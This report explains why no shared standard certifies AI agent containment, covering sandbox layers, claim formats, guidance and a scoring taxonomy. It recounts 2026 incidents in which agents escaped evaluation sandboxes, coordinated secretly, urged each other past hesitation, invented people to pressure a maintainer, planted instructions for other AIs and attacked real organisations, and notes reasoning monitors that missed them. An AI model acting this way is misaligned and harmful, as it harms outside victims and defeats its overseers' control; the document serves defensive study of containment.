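# Why there is no shared standard for proving that AI containment works across models, clouds and chips

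## Agents, containment and certification

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or calling online services, to carry out a task. Organisations that run agents usually limit what they can reach or affect, and these limits count as containment when something outside the model enforces them. A sandbox is the restricted computing environment in which an agent runs. A contained agent's boundary is the line between what it may affect and everything else. Certification is a much older practice, familiar from aircraft and electrical goods, in which an independent body formally states that a defined product or system meets a published standard.

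Suppose a bank is choosing between two coding agents. The suppliers use different models, cloud providers and chips, and both describe their agent as sandboxed. There is no accepted way for the bank, its regulator or the laboratories that built the models to tell which sandbox is stronger. This gap became pressing in the summer of 2026, when, according to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents operating beyond their intended boundaries.

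In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, tried a version of the bank's exercise. Using only public disclosures, he tried to score seven parts of the containment of one OpenAI test environment, but could not score most of them. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism, and its public account did not cover the file system or the limits on computing resources. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a related problem for buyers of finished tests, using a hypothetical evaluator who discovers after three months that a test was misconfigured. According to the commentary, most customers have probably not asked whether the evaluator could tell them if their own runs were affected.

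On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order gives SI the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new name therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "SI agents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These are AI agents in the ordinary sense. "AI" remains the term here, except in names and quotations.

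### The stack beneath a coding agent

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix a failing test in its code. The company rents a machine from a cloud provider, copies the code onto it and sets the agent to work.

The model is at the top of the stack. It receives and returns text. Given the task and a few source files, for example, it may return a request to run the test suite, but other software has to carry out the request. The rented machine often reaches the model over the network, while the model runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, in a data centre that its developer or a cloud company operates.

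The harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It sends the model the task and the files, runs the command in the model's reply, appends the output and sends the whole text back, repeating this until the work is done or someone stops it. A harness can block a command or wait for a person to approve it, but NVIDIA considers the harness a poor place for a security guarantee. Developers build harnesses to be modified, and safety rules written in them rely on assumptions about a model's behaviour that become outdated as models improve.

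The runtime sits beneath the harness. It isolates the agent, holds its credentials and enforces policy. The coding agent, for example, needs an access token to send its repair to the company's code repository. If the token is in a file inside the sandbox, the agent can read it and use it for anything the token allows. A runtime can instead keep the token outside the sandbox and attach it only to approved requests. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime, gives agents access to services without exposing the credentials, and its sandbox has no network path except through a supervising component, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. In NVIDIA's design, the harness starts inside the runtime, because an agent that has to call a control itself could skip it.

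The operating system comes next. Its core, the kernel, controls which files each program can open, what memory it can use and which connections it can make. On a rented machine, the operating system usually runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical server among several customers' virtual machines and keeps each one out of the others' memory. The cloud provider runs the hypervisor, and customers can rarely inspect it. The provider also runs many of the network switches, firewalls and gateways that the agent's traffic passes through on its way out.

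The processor is the lowest layer, and it enforces the separations that the kernel and the hypervisor depend on. For example, it stops an ordinary program from using the kernel's privileged instructions. An accelerator becomes part of the agent's boundary when the operator attaches one to the agent's own machine, perhaps so that the agent can train a small model. The accelerator's memory and driver software then need to be isolated too.

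Hardware can also have its own controls, which may not be available on other hardware. NVIDIA's Sentry is a watchdog that runs on a separate chip, out of the agents' reach. HotHardware reported at launch that the OpenShell runtime runs on both main processor families, x86 and Arm, while Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. A company that moved its coding agent from those servers to other hardware could lose Sentry and still accurately describe the agent as running in OpenShell.

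Different firms supply these layers, and customers increasingly choose them separately. Even with a single runtime, a company that permits three models, two harnesses, three clouds and two kinds of processor has 36 combinations. NVIDIA argues that such mixing only works if the runtime's guarantees hold whatever runs on top of it. If they do hold, the choice of model and harness doesn't matter, and the company needs evidence only for the six combinations of cloud and processor. If a stronger model can find a path that a weaker one missed, the company needs evidence for all 36. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a reason to expect the second outcome in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She said that an operator can harden a sandbox, but that six months later much more capable agents with the same motives will search it for holes. NVIDIA,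 which makes the runtime, presents its principle as a design requirement and gives no measurements to support it. It does concede that a policy can be wrong, and it asks suppliers to state the exact paths a security claim covers, its assumptions and its exclusions.

### What a container, a virtual machine and an allowlist restrict

A supplier who says "sandboxed" may mean any of several mechanisms, alone or together.

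A container is a group of programs with a private view of the machine, which the kernel provides. The coding agent in a container sees the company's code and the tools it needs, but not the host's other files or running programs. The operator can also cap its memory and processor time. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can undo the separation. An operator can also undo it by giving the container access to a sensitive folder or device.

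Engineers generally regard a virtual machine as a stronger barrier between an agent and its host than a container, which shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that took complete control of the operating system inside it would still have to get past the hypervisor, which usually exposes far fewer interfaces than a full kernel. But a virtual machine doesn't by itself restrict where the agent sends data or how it uses a password left inside.

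An egress allowlist is a list of permitted network destinations; traffic to any other address is blocked. For the coding agent, the list might hold the model's address, the code repository and a library of software packages. The list does not restrict what the agent does at those destinations, so the agent can still move data or create new computing resources through an allowed service. NVIDIA counts this among the common gaps in agent security. A program in the sandbox may be able to ignore the list if it is only a setting there, but not if every connection has to cross a gateway outside the sandbox. NIST recommends a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for whatever network access remains.

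The bank cannot simply rank its two offers, because these mechanisms guard against different things. If one agent runs in a virtual machine with open internet access and the other runs in a container behind a strict gateway, the first arrangement probably protects the host better, but the second is better at keeping customer records from leaving. The bank cannot say which is stronger until it specifies what it wants to protect and from which agent.

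### From requirement to certificate

Certification schemes exist to settle such questions for buyers who cannot settle them alone. A scheme starts with published requirements. One requirement for the coding agent might be that it cannot open a connection to any destination outside the list. A test method then specifies how to check the requirement, including the configuration, the kinds and number of attempts, and what counts as a failure. Without a test method, two honest laboratories can examine the same sandbox and reach different conclusions.

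An accreditation body assesses whether the laboratory is competent and impartial before anyone relies on its results. The laboratory runs the tests and reports the results. A certifier, in many schemes a separate organisation, compares the report with the pass mark and decides whether to issue a certificate for a named product, version and configuration. After issuing it, the certifier or its agents carry out surveillance by checking samples, changes and complaints, and the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate if the product no longer conforms. Buyers depend heavily on the certifier's power to do this, because a certificate that nobody can withdraw shows only that the product conformed when it was tested.

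A British case from November 2026 has some of these links. FIOR, a security company, makes a gateway that checks an agent's actions against policy before they execute. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, NCC Group, a test facility approved by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, evaluated 72 security claims about the product using the Centre's methodology. The assessors reviewed evidence that FIOR supplied and graded each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. They found no claim unmet and one in doubt, which concerned whether people with disabilities could install and use the product securely.

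An approved laboratory assessed the gateway using a published method. The product may carry a label as a result, but it has no certificate. The findings apply only to version 26.2. Later releases must be reassessed, and FIOR's founder said the first assessment took just under six months. The assessment is also of limited use to the bank because NCC Group examined whether the gateway can protect itself against attack, not whether it stops every kind of malicious action by an agent. The report is sound, but its result of "72 claims, none unmet" does not prove containment.

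### Testing, audit, attestation and certification

Suppliers offer several kinds of assurance under similar names. Testing means trying something and recording the result. For example, a laboratory attempts connections from inside the coding agent's sandbox to forbidden destinations and counts how many succeed. Auditing means comparing records and working practice with a set of rules. An auditor of the same sandbox asks who can edit the allowlist and whether anyone reviewed last month's edits.

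Attestation is signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of which hardware, firmware and software a machine is running. It lets the company check that its rented machine started the approved version of the runtime, but not whether that version is any good. (Accountants use "attestation" more broadly, for a professional's signed opinion, and suppliers may use it that way in their brochures.) In certification, an independent body judges evidence from tests and audits, and sometimes from attestation, against a published standard.

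An audit finding does not by itself make anyone act. *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (Observer, 2026) cites the British bank Barings, where the trader Nick Leeson also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades. Internal auditors flagged this weakness a year before the bank collapsed in 1995, but managers failed to deal with it promptly, and Leeson's hidden losses reached about £827 million. A certifier can give such a finding consequences by withdrawing the certificate, if customers or regulators require one.

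### What "no shared standard" means

AI containment already has government guidance, products and a standard for agents, so the gap is narrower than "no shared standard" may suggest. NIST has issued voluntary practices, and Australia has published *Securing AI testing environments*. University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes a playbook, released by Canada's AI safety institute, that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. Products such as OpenShell are available. Independent auditors verify compliance with AIUC-1, a standard for agents, and insurers write cover against it, according to Observer. Suppliers and buyers still lack four things: a common form of claim, so that "contained" means the same thing from every supplier; a common method for testing that claim; an agreed pass mark; and mutual recognition, under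 which a certifier in one country or market accepts another's result. No scheme that provides all four had come to light by early December 2026. In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. NIST was still planning to convene a task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, written ahead of a United Nations meeting on 15 December, reported that it was unsettled how international bodies, governments and independent evaluators would divide responsibilities and who could enforce them.

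## What a containment claim has to state

A standard needs a common form of claim before it can set a test method or a pass mark, because a laboratory can only test a claim that is precisely stated. A containment claim is a testable statement that a named boundary holds for stated agents, configurations and conditions over a stated period. "The agent is sandboxed" does not qualify, because hardly any test result could contradict it.

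Suppose one of the bank's two suppliers agreed to replace that sentence with something a laboratory could check. It might write:

> From 1 to 31 January 2027, agents in the bank's coding environment (workspace image 4.2, network policy 17, x86 virtual machines at cloud provider A) cannot exchange data, directly or through another system, with anything except the model's address, one code repository and the package library. They cannot read or change files outside their own copies of the code, obtain the repository's access token, or approve their own changes. The claim covers up to 20 agents at a time, built from model M with harness H, with the developer's safeguards switched off. Each agent can run any command in its workspace, install packages and propose changes to the repository. The claim holds even if the agents search for weaknesses, cooperate with each other or obey instructions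 that an outsider has planted in a package. It does not cover attacks by the cloud provider's staff or flaws in the processor. We ran 300 tests of 24 hours, each with 20 agents, and found no failures, so we are 95 per cent confident that agents would break these limits in fewer than one such run in a hundred.

The boundary here is a short list of things the agents may exchange data with. A supplier could easily leave out the words "or through another system", but the claim needs them because a sandbox can block every forbidden direct connection while a permitted service forwards the agent's requests to the wider internet.

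The forbidden effects include actions the agent must not take at permitted destinations. If the supplier had not mentioned approving changes, an agent could have approved its own work without violating the claim. A bank might also want to rule out payments or messages to customers. It might even want to limit what the agent can learn, which a claim about outgoing connections alone would not cover. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI reported that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

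The supplier then has to say which agents the claim covers, how many run at once, and what tools and authority they have. Tools are what an agent can call, such as a command line, and authority is what its credentials let it do with them. Two agents with the same command line pose very different risks if only one holds a token that can publish code to customers.

A containment claim has to state the configuration exactly enough for someone to check it later. SC Media's commentary on testing contracts proposes a dated record for every evaluation run, covering the version of the environment, the effective network policy, the model and its safeguards. The effective policy is the one the machines applied, which may differ from the one in the contract. SC Media notes that the record must still be usable when someone discovers that the promise of isolation was wrong.

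The assumed adversary is whoever the boundary has to withstand. NIST advises operators to design controls in the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so a supplier's assumption that the agent will cooperate is inconsistent with that advice. The bank's supplier openly states that it trusts the cloud provider's staff and the processor, so the bank can decide whether to accept that.

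The supplier qualifies the word "cannot" in its first sentence by stating how long the claim holds and how confident it is. After its July incident, OpenAI concluded that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks can together open a gap. The bank learns from the stated confidence how much testing supports the claim, and under which conditions.

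A supplier can make almost any claim true by narrowing it. If this supplier excluded flaws in the package library, it would have far less to prove, but the bank would be much less protected. The bank should therefore ask both suppliers for claims that cover the same boundary, effects and adversary.

### Hugging Face: a broken boundary

Containment can fail in ways that call for different remedies. An agent may break a boundary by getting past a control that was in force. The boundary may be misconfigured, so that the control the operator relied on was never in force. The operator may also deliberately leave a channel open, which an agent then uses for a purpose the operator would have forbidden. The incidents of summer 2026 include all three kinds of failure.

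In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. Each run had its own container, and separate controls governed the network. Agents got software packages from an internal service so that the containers didn't have to connect directly to the public internet. In most settings, OpenAI also intended its agents to work in isolation from one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

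This design depended on the package service carrying only packages. The service had its own internet access and contained previously unknown flaws. Agents got through it to the internet and searched Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets, for solutions to their tasks.

OpenAI was therefore wrong about the boundary, and it was also wrong about the adversary. It had designed its controls against uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. It had not expected agents in separate runs to pool what they found, but the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to each other, Axios reported. When this began in May, they didn't need to exploit a flaw, because they could leave notes in the package service using credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software. Even this boundary failure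 therefore began with a permitted channel.

OpenAI had already tried once to repair the boundary, by blocking the paths it knew about on 5 and 6 July. Those fixes gave it no evidence about the rest of the boundary. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July by another route.

The agents ran code on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset service, gained access to production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

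Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, without knowing which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not yet know of its own part in it. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July and concerned activity on its own systems. Its staff connected the two events a day later.

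### Anthropic and Irregular: a misconfigured boundary

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the test environments. The model's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

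Anthropic believed that these environments had no internet access and told the models so in its prompts. Access was open because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, so the claim was wrong about the configuration. No agent had to defeat any safeguard, and checking the network paths before the runs could have revealed the problem without using an agent. The claim also lacked a statement of authority, because the prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the text.

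In the incident that Anthropic judged most serious, the agents extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic contacted two of the affected organisations before it disclosed the incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

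In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) raised the count from three incidents to four. It explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts that included an incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. A retrospective review can miss incidents if its list of runs is incomplete, which is one more reason to record the configuration of each run at the time.

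The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as one problem in the supply of evaluations, since the same partner, Irregular, built all the tests. OpenAI also had an incident involving Irregular. Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts differ on how far the fault extended. According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic described a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Customers would need to know which account is right to work out whether the fault affected their own tests.

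### The UK institute: a permitted channel

AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times in July, using seven models and two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and show what they could do, and it used virtual machines to isolate them from its other systems. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

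In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The sandbox was never breached, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack the institute's systems. A claim that "agents cannot reach AISI's internal network" would have passed.

Nothing limited the agents' effects at the far end of the open connection. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Some runs also had a configuration fault, in which the prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Agents also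 went out of bounds in some runs without this fault.

AISI found no real-world harm, though it said harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it in an isolated environment. The activity began on 25 July and was discovered on 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but nobody had built real-time monitoring for this evaluation.

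The remedy depends on the kind of failure. If an agent broke through a boundary, the operator has to strengthen the control and test it against more capable agents. If the sandbox was misconfigured, the operator has to verify the settings before every run. If the agent used a permitted channel, the operator has to rewrite the containment claim, because more sandbox escape tests would not help. AISI has since begun adding fine-grained network controls to its simulated networks, and now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

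### Protections that are not containment

Operators also use protections other than containment, and their accounts of an incident often fail to distinguish between them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that every alignment technique fails under some conditions, and that the AI safety community has therefore increasingly adopted defence in depth, in which several protections back each other up. A buyer can count the layers only if each has its own evidence.

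Alignment concerns what an agent tries to do, and containment concerns what it can do. AISI's sandbox held while the agent inside it deceived strangers. The reverse happened in one of the Irregular incidents, where an internal research model had open access to the internet but stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

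In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational error because the models appeared to believe the internet was part of the simulation. It later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the real internet more obvious, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A sentence in a prompt about where the model is, or what it may touch, is therefore poor support for a containment claim, because at best it changes what the agent attempts.

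Refusal safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. All three organisations had switched off or reduced some of them to measure what the models could do. The results might have been very different with the safeguards on. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked all three of the incidents it first reported. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt. But neither measure would have closed the open connection, and some customers don't get the filters. Invited organisations receive Mythos 5 for defensive security work without the filters built into Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A supplier who relies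 on safeguards therefore has to include them in the stated configuration.

Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. A thief could copy the weights from a storage server without touching the sandbox, then run the model with no containment, and the containment claim about the sandbox would still be true. In the incidents that Anthropic first reported, the containment boundary failed, but no model tried to copy itself out. Weight security and containment overlap when the agent itself could steal the weights, and NIST specifically calls for finding and restricting channels for copying them.

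Monitoring shows people what an agent is doing, but it does not by itself stop the agent. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on the company's research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that this was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

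A containment claim should include any monitor that blocks actions before they take effect, because it limits what the agent can do. A laboratory can test such a monitor like any other control. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A separate set of monitors, which read the models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Monitors that rely on the model's reasoning can therefore fail for the same reason as alignment.

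### The US definition of a control incident

In October 2026 NIST and its two partner agencies defined an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only those the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss stops short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

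The definition of a control incident is broader than a breach of containment. An event can qualify even if no outsider is harmed and the agent crosses no technical boundary. NIST distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as the one at Hugging Face was. The agencies also have in mind agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authority.

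The Hugging Face case fits the definition easily. The other two fit only because the definition includes the word "implicitly". Anthropic's prompts told the models to break into a company and set no limits on where to look. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Both cases count only if everyone understood an unwritten rule that real companies and people were out of bounds. That reading is reasonable for an incident report, but two laboratories could disagree about an unwritten policy. A containment claim avoids the dispute by listing the forbidden effects in advance.

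"Uninstructed" is a harder term. It means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. A footnote applies this to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and to intentionally backdoored models, which someone has altered to misbehave on a signal. NIST treats the resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. Two lawyers writing in National Law Review (2026) call "uninstructed" the critical qualifier and expect the definition to be used beyond incident response, shaping contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

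The exclusion makes sense for incident response. When an agent departs from its task unprompted, that points to a problem in training or in the task. Obeying a planted message points instead to an attacker, and the existing definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers many such attacks. Counting both together would make it harder to learn how often agents misbehave unprompted.

A containment standard should not copy the US definition's exclusion of escapes in which the agent was following instructions. If customer records leave a bank, it makes no difference to the customers whether the agent had the idea itself or found it in a software package. The exclusion would let a supplier disregard escapes that began with a planted instruction, which is one of the easiest ways for an outsider to make an agent test its boundary. It would also undermine testing, because laboratories often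 tell an agent to try to cross a boundary to find out whether it holds. If the agent escaped, the escape would not count because the agent was following its operator's instructions.

The cause can also be hard to establish. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent recognised that running code on an outside company's system was probably unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI. The message worked much like a prompt injection, but no human attacker wrote it, and NIST's definition leaves unclear whether another agent can be an adversarial source. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to plant instructions for other people's AI systems to find. If one of those systems had obeyed, the same events would have been a control incident for AISI but only an attack for the hijacked system's owner.

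A containment claim means that an agent cannot produce the listed effects even if it obeys a planted instruction. This answers suppliers who might object that a standard which counted prompt injection would fail everyone, because no product can stop an agent from obeying a well-disguised instruction. If a planted message persuades the bank's coding agent to ruin its own copy of the code, the boundary has still held, although the agent has behaved badly. The boundary fails if the message persuades the agent to send the access token to a stranger and the token goes out. The laboratory should count the failure whatever the cause and record the cause separately, which would let NIST keep its narrower category for studying why agents act without instructions.

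## What existing guidance and scoring schemes cover

After a supplier writes the bank a precise containment claim, somebody has to test it and decide whether the result is good enough. Several documents published in 2026 might help. The bank can ask the same five questions about each: what it covers, whether it has a test method, whether it has a pass mark, who checks the result, and whether a buyer can compare results across models, clouds and chips.

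### The American practices

NIST and its two partner agencies published their ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests. The practices cover every stage of an incident, from preparation to public reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, as the bank would.

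The first practice calls for operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before putting those controls into use. An AI attacker makes the test realistic because the boundary has to contain agents, but an attacker that succeeds is then outside the boundary. NIST therefore limits AI attackers to cases where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, and it leaves the attack testing of critical systems to future work. For now, an operator could follow the practice fully and never test its most important boundaries against a capable agent.

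The seventh practice, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, covers what an operator should do before restarting agents after an incident. The operator rebuilds the environment from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, container images and tool settings, and patches or reports any flaw that the agent exploited. It then checks that the monitors, logs, allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. It also checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded steps. Finally, it documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

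Replaying an incident is close to a real test method, because a control either catches the recorded steps or doesn't, but it tests only one route. OpenAI's fixes in early July might well have passed a replay of the earlier escapes, yet they did not stop the next one. Running the agent again from scratch would search more widely, but a single safe run is weak evidence. *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an ExecutiveGov article on a NIST workshop held in May, reports that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

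The practices leave the final decision to senior leaders, and organisations should start or resume work only if those leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. Two companies could therefore make different decisions from identical test records while both following the guidance. NIST has also left an incident severity scale to future work, so there is no common measure of how bad a failure must be to count as "significant".

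The operator does most of the checking itself, though the practices advise it to bring in independent external auditors. The choice of auditors is already disputed. Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known non-profits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. METR's president told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read.

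TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that the practices name four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but leave out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. The criticism is fair about monitoring, although the practices do tell operators to limit an agent's access and revoke any credentials it obtained. For the bank, the code repository's own access log would be valuable evidence because the agent doesn't write it. Participants in NIST's workshop raised the related problem that an agent with access to several connected services may keep acting after the operator has isolated one machine.

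The practices are voluntary, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. A court could then ask whether an operator had attacked its own controls before using them, but it would still have no threshold for deciding whether the attack was hard enough. The bank would also have no figure for comparing two suppliers that both follow all ten practices.

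### Australia's guidance and Britain's rebuilt environment

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It covers tests of agents' cyber abilities where the agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where the tester has reduced the model's safeguards. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, to issue credentials that expire quickly, and not to rely only on prompts or built-in safeguards. It explicitly excludes production environments, where agents do live work, so it would not cover the bank's coding agents in daily use. The Directorate has a separate publication on the wider risks of adopting agents.

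One of its key actions is to test the emergency shutdown and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A laboratory could easily turn this into a measurement by giving the stop command and timing how long the agents keep acting. But the key actions set no time limit, so an assessor couldn't use them to judge whether AISI acted fast enough in July, when it stopped its runs within an hour of the alert. The document also uses "testing harness" for all the controls, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure around a test, which is far more than a harness such as Claude Code. A supplier who certified "the harness" would therefore be promising very different things depending on which meaning was intended.

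The UK institute has described its own fixes rather than written rules for others. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while an evaluation runs, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that staff had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could then resume most, but not all, of its evaluation activity. It calls the work so far a first phase and says more remains to be done.

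AISI had therefore worked through something like the seventh American practice two weeks before the agencies published it. But its stated condition for restarting was that its staff had made the promised changes, whereas an outside laboratory would want to know whether agents as capable as those in July had attacked the new controls and failed. The Centre's support gives the account more weight than a purely internal review would have, but AISI itself designed the environment, operates it and decided to restart.

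### The agent sandbox taxonomy

None of this official guidance would give the bank a score, but *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a community project by the developer georgebuilds, proposes an open scheme for scoring sandboxes. The scheme dates from March 2026 and was still awaiting community review when Coder's chief executive used it for his exercise in TechRadar. He concluded that a standard definition of "sandboxed", or something close to one, now exists. His company sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in how buyers grade them.

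The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each layer two numbers. Strength runs from 0 to 4 and describes how hard the agent would find it to get around the control:

- 0: there is no enforcement.
- 1: the agent's own process can ignore the control, as with a network setting that programs are merely expected to respect.
- 2: separate software enforces the control. The agent cannot switch it off from inside, but the operator can reconfigure it.
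- 3: the operating system's kernel enforces the control, and not even the operator can weaken it during the session.
- 4: the processor enforces the separation, or the thing to be protected is simply absent, as in a sandbox with no network device.

Granularity is scored from 0 to 3 and describes how finely the operator can set the control. A score of 1 means on or off, 2 means a list of what is allowed or blocked, and 3 means rules based on the content of each request, which could let an agent read a record but not delete it. The taxonomy tags each product with the operating system and infrastructure it needs, such as "linux", "docker" or "cloud", but doesn't score portability.

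Together the scores form a product's fingerprint, which can reveal weaknesses that the label "sandboxed" doesn't. georgebuilds gives E2B, a cloud sandbox, the top strength score for separating the agent from its host, but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can freely read any secrets the customer passes in. He considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials the most common setup, and thinks it gives a false sense of security.

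### Scoring an invented sandbox

Suppose the bank's first supplier offers the sandbox described in the table below. The scores follow the taxonomy's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*. Each score shows strength before the decimal point and granularity after it.

| Layer | What the invented sandbox does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | Runs each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel | 4.1 |
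| Resource limits | Fixes memory, processor and disk when the machine starts | 4.2 |
| File system | Gives each session a separate disk, with no host files on it | 4.1 |
| Network | Lets traffic through the hypervisor to three listed addresses only | 3.2 |
| Credentials | Keeps the repository token in a service outside the sandbox | 4.3 |
| Action governance | Refuses a list of dangerous commands | 1.2 |
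| Observability | Logs every command, file operation and tool call | 2.2 |

The command list scores only 1 because an agent can usually achieve the same effect with a command that isn't on it.

The guide then uses fixed rules to determine which of seven threats the sandbox addresses. The theft of data, for example, counts as addressed if the file system, network and credential layers each have a strength of at least 2. The invented sandbox fully addresses five threats. It partly addresses destructive operations and persistence (effects that outlast the sandbox), because both depend on action governance. The guide also recommends a minimum strength of 4 in compute isolation if the agent runs untrusted code, and of 2 in action governance if no person approves the agent's actions. Under this advice, the bank should either add a stronger policy control or keep human approval of the agent's actions.

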